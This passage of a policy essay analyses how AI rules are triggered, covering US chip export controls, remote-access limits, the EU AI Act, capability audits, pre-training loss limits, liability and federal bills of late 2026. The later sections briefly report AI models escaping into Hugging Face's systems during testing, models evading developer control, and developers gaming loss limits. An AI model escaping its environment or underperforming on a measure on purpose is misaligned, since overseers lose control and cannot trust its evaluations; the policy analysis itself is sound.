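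Even the H20 lost little performance for some work. A language model must read its parameters from memory to write each word, so memory bandwidth often limits how fast it can answer. The H20 has about a fifth more bandwidth than the H100. A limit on arithmetic speed suited the way developers trained models in 2022 fairly well, but it is less suitable now that they use so much computation for running models and reinforcement learning, in which a model writes enormous numbers of practice answers.

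The same 2023 document records that companies found the original rule hard to follow. One commenter thought that only a small group of experts could fully understand it and that others would refuse lawful sales out of caution. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. Another commenter estimated that the rule affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items. A rule based on a number is easy to apply only after someone has worked out which number applies to each item.

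BIS also accepts very broad categories when they carry few restrictions. In 2022 it listed any chip capable of 8 trillion operations a second (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022), a threshold many phones exceed. But this lower category requires a licence for only a few destinations, and the 2023 rule extended an existing exception for consumer devices to cover it.

### What a factory can see

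A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know a chip's TPP. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, told the US government that one of its chips had been found in an AI processor from Huawei, which was already under strict American controls.

Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. They can rebut the presumption with a data sheet from a designer that BIS trusts. They can also rebut it by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion), if they package it outside China or use an approved packaging company.

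A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a chip of 250 square millimetres has at most 25 billion transistors and falls below the threshold. The transistor count is a proxy for TPP, which is itself a proxy for what somebody could do with the chip. The test errs on the side of control, since a harmless phone processor with many transistors also needs paperwork, but the foundry can apply it without trusting its customer.

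Unlike the compute thresholds in state laws, this limit rises on a set schedule for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI processors. It increases to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The drafters evidently expected ordinary chips to keep gaining transistors.

### A chip that never enters the United States

Most of these chips are made in Asia. American law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US control some goods made abroad because American technology, software or equipment was used to produce them.

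Suppose a company in Taiwan designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000, has a local foundry make it, and wants to sell it to a cloud company in Shanghai. A lawyer would check the sale in roughly this order:

1. The chip scores above 4,800, so it is of a controlled type.
2. The foundry's production line depends on American etching machines, or on machines that somebody built with American technology. That makes the chip a "direct product" of that technology. Certain American design software would be enough as well.
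3. The chip therefore counts as subject to US export rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this now applies wherever in the world the chip is going.
4. China is among the destinations that require a licence, so the Taiwanese company must apply to Washington.

If the buyer were a German car maker in Munich, the chip would still be subject to US rules, but the sale would need no licence. The sale would need one if the Munich buyer belonged to a Chinese parent company.

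Total processing performance (TPP) identifies the worrying chips. Production history gives the United States a legal connection to a sale between two foreign companies, even though a chip is no more dangerous for having been made with an American etching machine. A harm-based trigger could hardly provide that connection, because officials would have to show that a particular chip helped train a model that helped design a particular missile. That would happen years later inside a foreign military's secret programme, with no defendant whom an American court could reach. The production history already exists on the day of the sale, and a foundry that ignores the rule could lose access to American machines and spare parts.

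Nobody can tell which machines made a chip by inspecting it, just as a laboratory cannot always tell an edited plant from a conventional one. Companies therefore rely on certificates that suppliers pass along the supply chain. BIS publishes a model certificate, and in 2023 it added warning signs to help companies recognise direct products. This system works because only a few foundries can make such chips and their equipment is well known.

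The US government has gradually widened the rule's reach. In December 2024 it extended the rule to more foreign-made goods and added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of American rules, so even using one could be illegal.

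But the trigger depends on American equipment being hard to replace. A Chinese foundry that used only Chinese tools and software would fall outside it, however powerful its chips. The trigger also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to buy equipment elsewhere, since using American machines makes their products subject to American law. In 2023, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS answered that it shared the concern about controls that only one country imposes.

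### What the exporter has to know

Other controls depend on the buyer's purpose, which makes them closer to rules keyed to harm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a control on items intended for a supercomputer in China, which can require a licence even for chips that would otherwise be too slow to need one. An older rule similarly covers certain goods meant for the armed forces of China and several other countries.

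These rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the purpose. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and an exporter can't avoid the rules by deliberately not asking. The government's guidance lists warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. An exporter who sees such a sign has to look into it.

Even the supercomputer control needs a technical definition. BIS counts a system as a supercomputer if it can perform at least 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or twice that on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. Military purpose can't be measured this way. The buyer decides what to tell the exporter, and a chip sold to a university for weather forecasting can be used to simulate a warhead the next week.

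In the 2022 rule, BIS gave a further reason for not relying on the buyer's stated purpose, which was China's policy of military-civil fusion. Under this policy, the state tries to make civilian technology available to the armed forces. A civilian company may have to share what it buys, so an exporter learns little from knowing that the buyer is civilian. This is a decent argument for controlling every fast chip, but it also means refusing to sell to a hospital because of what an army might do with the hospital's computers.

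The government can also restrict exports to named users. Suppliers need a licence to sell most American goods to a company on the Entity List. The list is easy to check, but it is also fairly easy to set up a new company that isn't on it.

### Model weights

For a few months the United States also planned to control models themselves. A model's weights are its parameters, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule created a worldwide licence requirement for closed weights, which the developer keeps private, if training took more than 10^26 operations.

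The requirement could also reach foreign developers who had trained such a model on controlled chips. Those chips were made with American machines, so the model's production history would have given the US government a claim over its weights even if no American had handled them.

Published weights were exempt. Officials can't usefully license the export of something anybody can download, but the exemption meant the control didn't cover the models that a hostile government could get most easily. The control also covered American companies that wanted to run their own models in data centres abroad, where somebody might steal them. Companies based in allied countries had an exception.

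Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The formal repeal in November 2026 removed the category for model weights. American export law therefore now has no threshold for training compute.

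The control probably wouldn't have lasted long in its original form. Kumar and Manning point out that BIS could have raised or lowered the threshold. They forecast that more and more models would exceed 10^26 operations, which was a reason to raise it. But by Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below the threshold, which would have been a reason to lower it. A control on weights also wouldn't have stopped a foreign developer from paying to use a model over the internet and distilling it.

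### Renting instead of buying

Until last month, a Chinese company could lawfully use chips remotely that it couldn't lawfully buy. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could import H100s and rent them to a laboratory in Beijing. Because the chips never entered China, a rule about where chips go didn't cover the rental.

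The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. (The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", as an executive order now requires.)

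Morrison Foerster explain that a volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s or 5,068 H20s. The limit applies to one data centre or to several networked to work as a whole. The table shows how the limit would apply to some invented customers, assuming each data centre outside the United States is in Japan and needs more chips or a change of use to serve them.

| Customer and chips | Licence under the remote-access rule |
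|---|---|
| Chinese laboratory, 700 H100s | Not needed |
| Chinese laboratory, 1,000 H100s | Needed |
| Chinese laboratory, 700 H100s at each of two linked data centres | Needed |
| Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company, 1,000 H100s | Needed |
| Chinese shopping app, 1,000 H100s to recommend products | Not needed |
| Chinese laboratory, 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Apparently not needed, since nobody exports a chip |

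The 12 million limit still permits large training runs. In a year at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, 758 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just short of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months. A laboratory could also rent from several unconnected companies that each stay below the limit, though a single training run works badly across data centres that aren't closely linked.

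The rule still applies after chips are sold. A data centre that served only Japanese banks needs a licence if it starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply.

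A rule based on where the customer is headquartered closes the most obvious way around a destination rule, and a supplier can usually find out where a customer is based. But the customer's identity is another proxy. The rule covers a Chinese company that models protein folding but may not cover a Chinese engineer's start-up in Dubai. BIS also expects suppliers to investigate direct and indirect ownership, which is difficult when the customer is a shell company three layers below its ultimate owner.

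Only the exemption for recommender systems, such as those behind online shops and social media feeds, depends on what the customer does with the chips. BIS thinks these systems don't pose the same threat. The exemption spares large, mostly harmless businesses, but a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model by loading different software, so the rule relies on the data centre's operator to notice the change.

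BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone there might divert them, but it exempts American-owned companies that report their shipments. So the government also kept the older trigger based on location. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects significantly more scrutiny of sales to data centres that serve other companies.

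The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledges in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The public can comment until 19 January 2027. It is too early to know whether the rule works.

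### Smuggling, sales and the gap between models

Smugglers have evaded the older controls on chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the trade is hard to observe. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips were sold in China in three months of 2025.

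If all 140,000 smuggled chips were H100s, their combined TPP would have been about 2.2 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia legally sold about a million H20s in 2024, with a combined TPP of 2.4 billion. On those figures, China got nearly as much computing power from smugglers as from the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that enforcement deserves as much attention as where to set the limit.

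The US government has meanwhile changed its policy on legal sales several times. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and connection speeds. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

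In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a 25% share. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the limit of 4,800 and nearly seven times the H20's score. In January 2026 BIS began to consider such sales case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, subject to conditions such as testing in the United States. The 4,800 limit did not change. It determines which sales need permission, but the government can still give permission for almost any of them.

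These reversals make the limits' effects hard to measure. Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It had earlier found that about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify was in the United States and 15% was in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been.

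Liang had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, so that remark is fairly good evidence that the controls hurt. A gap of seven months doesn't show how much they hurt, because American companies were already ahead and richer before 2022. The gap in models is also smaller than the gap in chips would suggest, because Chinese developers have used their chips efficiently, rented others abroad and learned from American models. The controls were meant to prevent weapons, and none of this evidence shows whether they prevented any.

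### Are specification limits worth having?

The main advantage of a limit on TPP is that an exporter can apply it from a data sheet before the chip ships, without guessing what a foreign army will do. Very few companies can make such chips, so officials can watch most of the supply, which would be impossible for software. A buyer who has to use H20s instead of H100s needs nearly seven times as many to do the same amount of computation, plus the electricity and buildings to run them. The limit can therefore make a large training run slower and more expensive even if smugglers and chip designers partly defeat it.

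However, designers can build chips that fall just within each limit. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 limits, and it stayed on sale for months. Companies also predictably stockpile chips before new controls take effect, which BIS cited in 2023 when it refused to give them six months' notice. The limits apply to individual chips, although the danger comes from thousands of them working together. They also keep chips from many people who would have used them to detect tumours or sell consumer goods, and they shield Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia, which would otherwise dominate their market.

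That last objection may be the most serious. If the controls help Huawei build a competitive industry, the United States will eventually lose both its sales and its production-based claim over the chips. How quickly that happens depends mostly on whether China can replace foreign chipmaking equipment, so controls on that equipment probably matter more than the exact TPP limit.

A fixed performance limit also covers more products every year. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, slightly exceeded the limit of 4,800 in 2023, so Nvidia sold Chinese gamers a version with about 10% fewer cores. Restricting such products is acceptable if the purpose is to hold China to a fixed level of computing power. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", and a fixed limit widens the lead as American chips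 improve. Selling the H200 while holding back newer chips follows the older policy of staying a generation or two ahead, and under that policy the limit should rise with each generation.

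## Rules that combine the two kinds of trigger

American export licensing for chips combines method and effect. A chip's processing score determines whether its sale needs a licence, and an official then considers the buyer and the purpose before deciding whether to grant one. Under several AI laws and bills, officials similarly use a fact about how something was made to decide what to examine, then use evidence about its effects to decide what to do.

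### Reviewing only the AI-made posts

A platform can do this with posts. In the invented example from earlier, AI made 200,000 of 1,000,000 posts, including 3,000 of the 10,000 harmful ones. A review costs 0.2 per post, and reviewers detect 80% of the harmful posts they see and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones. Suppose they check only the AI-made posts and the platform takes down whatever they flag, so each harmless post taken down costs k = 5. The table applies the earlier cost formula to two values of h, the damage done by a harmful post that nobody catches.

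| Posts reviewed | Harmless posts removed | Harmful posts missed | Total cost, h = 20 | Total cost, h = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| All 1,000,000 | 19,800 | 2,000 | 339,000 | 399,000 |
| 200,000 made with AI | 3,940 | 7,600 | 211,700 | 439,700 |
| 200,000 made with AI, plus 20,000 others that users reported | 4,300 | 6,000 | 185,500 | 365,500 |

When h is 20, filtering for AI-made posts and checking only those costs far less than checking everything, but slightly more than doing nothing. When h is 50, checking everything is cheaper than using the filter, because the filter keeps 7,000 harmful posts from the reviewers and each one does more damage than when h is 20. Among the first three rows, the filter is the best choice only when h is between about 25 and 43.

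It does so poorly because AI-made posts are only slightly more likely than others to be harmful. A random sample of 200,000 posts would contain about 2,000 harmful ones, while the filter finds 3,000.

In the last row, users can also send posts to review. I assume that they report 20,000 posts made without AI and that one in ten of these is harmful, a much higher rate than among the AI-made posts. This combination has the lowest cost of the four at both values of h, but it works only if someone reads the reports. Six users reported the fake video from Haifa, and Meta's systems never passed their reports to a reviewer.

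### Presumption and designation in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models also have a filter and a second way for models to qualify. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider should therefore find the presumption easier to rebut as its model ages.

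The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it should consider. Some concern method, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. Others concern capability, such as test results and how autonomously the model works. The rest concern reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

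The threshold mainly decides who has to produce the evidence. The provider must argue for excluding a model above it, while the Commission must argue for including one below it. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold suits distilled models, which can stay far below it, but an official has to notice the model first because its provider has no duty to report it. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so designation is largely untested.

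The Commission can also move the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period they can extend to six. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature has to pass them. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislatures to allow changes to the metric as well as the threshold, which is good advice when compute has become a worse guide to capability.

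An official who can quickly raise the threshold when harmless models are crossing it can also use that power to do one company a favour.

### Revenue and spending

American drafters more often combine compute with a company's revenue, as California and New York do for their heavier duties. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, used the same $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers, measured over the previous calendar year, ArcaMax reported. The original FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, also varied its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

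Revenue is easy to audit, but last year's revenue is a poor guide to a fast-growing company. Suppose a start-up earned $50 million in 2026 and released the world's most capable model in January 2027. Under a test based on the previous year's revenue, it would have none of the heavier duties until 2028, even if it earned billions in 2027.

A law that requires both conditions covers fewer harmless developers but also fewer dangerous ones, because a developer that fails either one is exempt. The drafters can't fix this by making either condition sufficient, since a revenue test on its own would cover supermarkets. A test based on spending on AI research would work better alone, because hardly any company spends $1 billion a year on it, the figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, without being a serious AI developer. A spending test also stays useful when companies learn to train better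 models with less compute, although accountants would argue about which salaries count as AI research.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

If compute is a poor guide to capability, a law could use capability tests instead. AI companies already use such tests in their voluntary safety frameworks. A developer specifies in advance which abilities would worry it, tests its models for them, and uses the results to decide on safeguards and release.

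*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one of the more realistic tests. To find out whether a model would help somebody attack with a biological weapon, testers ask novices to carry out simulated versions of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and compare how often each group succeeds. If 5% of the novices succeeded without the model and 25% succeeded with it, that would be much better evidence of danger than any FLOP count.

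Such a test is also slow and expensive, comes too late for duties that apply during training, and covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high "elicitation", the work put into prompts, tools and surrounding software to get the best performance from a model. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar effect when it gave agents more tokens. So a law that covers "a model that can break into a company's network" has to specify with what tools and after how much spending.

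In the voluntary frameworks, the developer writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check the developer's claims. They think testing a model in isolation isn't enough, because risk also depends on the company's security and how it makes decisions. They warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, and recommend a new review after each major release or serious incident.

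Even an auditor with good access may not be able to show the public much. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. That concern is reasonable, but a company challenging a regulator's decision in court would want to see the evidence behind similar decisions about its competitors.

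### One score for many tests

A regulator could avoid choosing a single test by using an index. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, using a method from educational testing that *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. In its simplest form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because models and benchmarks share one scale, a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, and harder benchmarks can replace old ones in the index.

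An advantage of an index threshold over a compute threshold is that better training methods don't make it obsolete. Those methods raise a model's score, so a more capable model crosses the threshold however little compute its training used.

But the formula also shows that scores barely rise with capability once a test is too easy. A model should score about 98% if a(C − D) is 4, and about 99.8% if it is 6. The second model is much more capable, yet a few errors in the answer key could hide the difference. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releasing models partly by showing an upper limit on the risk. A failed test can show such a limit, but a model that passes every test may be slightly or vastly better than the tests require. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add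 that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

An overall score can also miss a specialized model, such as a dangerous biological model that would fail most school mathematics. An index would therefore need a separate threshold for biology, just as the 2023 American order set a separate compute threshold for biological models.

### A limit on pre-training loss

Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based on pre-training loss, a test of capability that a developer can run partway through training. As Kaplan describes the proposal, laboratories would stay within each limit until they had made enough progress on safety to reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

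Pre-training loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which can be large. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

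A developer could also cheat by deliberately raising its model's loss. Loss is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that an extremely capable model could do without the letter Z. Suppose a developer trained its model to give any token containing that letter a probability of 10^-20, and one token in 500 contains it. Each of those tokens would add about 46 to the total, so the average would rise by about 0.09.

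In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, the trick would conceal about seven months of progress. An auditor who read the model's output would soon notice something was wrong, but a less obvious trick might work.

Comparing companies is also difficult, because OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own codebase, which its competitors don't have. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be better than none, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone. Both judgments seem right to me, provided that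 nobody uses loss alone.

### Reports and lawsuits after something goes wrong

Other duties begin only after an incident. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. These duties also combine the two kinds of trigger, because training compute determines who must report and an incident determines when.

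Reports could help a legislature check whether its threshold is in the right place, but only if developers below it also have to file them. Otherwise, officials would hear about every serious accident with a large model but very few with small ones, and might conclude that small models are safe. A report costs far less than an audit, so it would make sense to require reports from many more developers. Bommasani and colleagues add that reports of harm can reveal problems that regulators already have the authority to address.

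Lawsuits are another way to reach developers below a threshold. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a discussion draft of the federal SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability should work well in cases like the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems, where the victim was a company that could sue and the developer could afford to pay. By Shavell's reasoning, it would work badly for an epidemic, where the damage would exceed what any developer owns.

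Much depends on what "unintended" means. If somebody tells a model to break into a hospital's computers, the user intended the attack even though the developer didn't. A court might then leave the hospital to sue the user, who could be anonymous and unable to pay. A blueprint for AI governance that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed had a similar gap: it relied on liability for severe harms to enforce its other duties, but stated this only as a principle, without a workable standard. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that another House draft, from October 2026, aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

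### The federal bills of late 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released their draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

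The table compares them, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, with a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises that draft.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | When the government can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | If it is dangerous, though there are no binding federal safety standards |
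| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Until it has approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | If it seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay | If it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |

The Anthropic draft has the most precise harm condition, which includes a requirement that the risk come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who finds such a risk has 72 hours to report it. David Sacks's criticism suggests that this draft also treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. If so, it combines a broad method-based trigger for oversight with a very narrow harm-based trigger for blocking a release.

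That order is sensible, but the condition for blocking may be too narrow. Nobody can calculate whether a new model will injure 40 people or 60, and a developer could argue that a risk isn't imminent if it depends on some future criminal. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

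The MONITOR Act reverses the burden of proof. If a government must show danger before it can block a release, developers can release a model whenever officials are too slow or too uncertain to act, whereas under a licensing rule the same delay would hold the model back. A licence therefore protects the public better when officials know little, but an understaffed agency would also delay many harmless models. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that the testing requirement in the blueprint it reviewed would be effective only if the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

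The SAFE AI Act draft would let officials use nearly every kind of trigger. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. The rules would therefore be more likely to cover an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. CAISI could also require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

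A ban on automated research would be a rule about method, but the method is part of the harm as well as a proxy for it. If AI systems design their successors without people who understand the work, humans lose control, which is part of what the rule is meant to prevent. A regulator would still need to observe how the research is done. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Most of this information is available only to the company, which is a good reason for the SAFE draft to put evaluators inside the company.

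*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, outlines legislation with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency authority would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, any FLOP threshold that Congress wrote into the law today would be about 15 times too high when it took effect.
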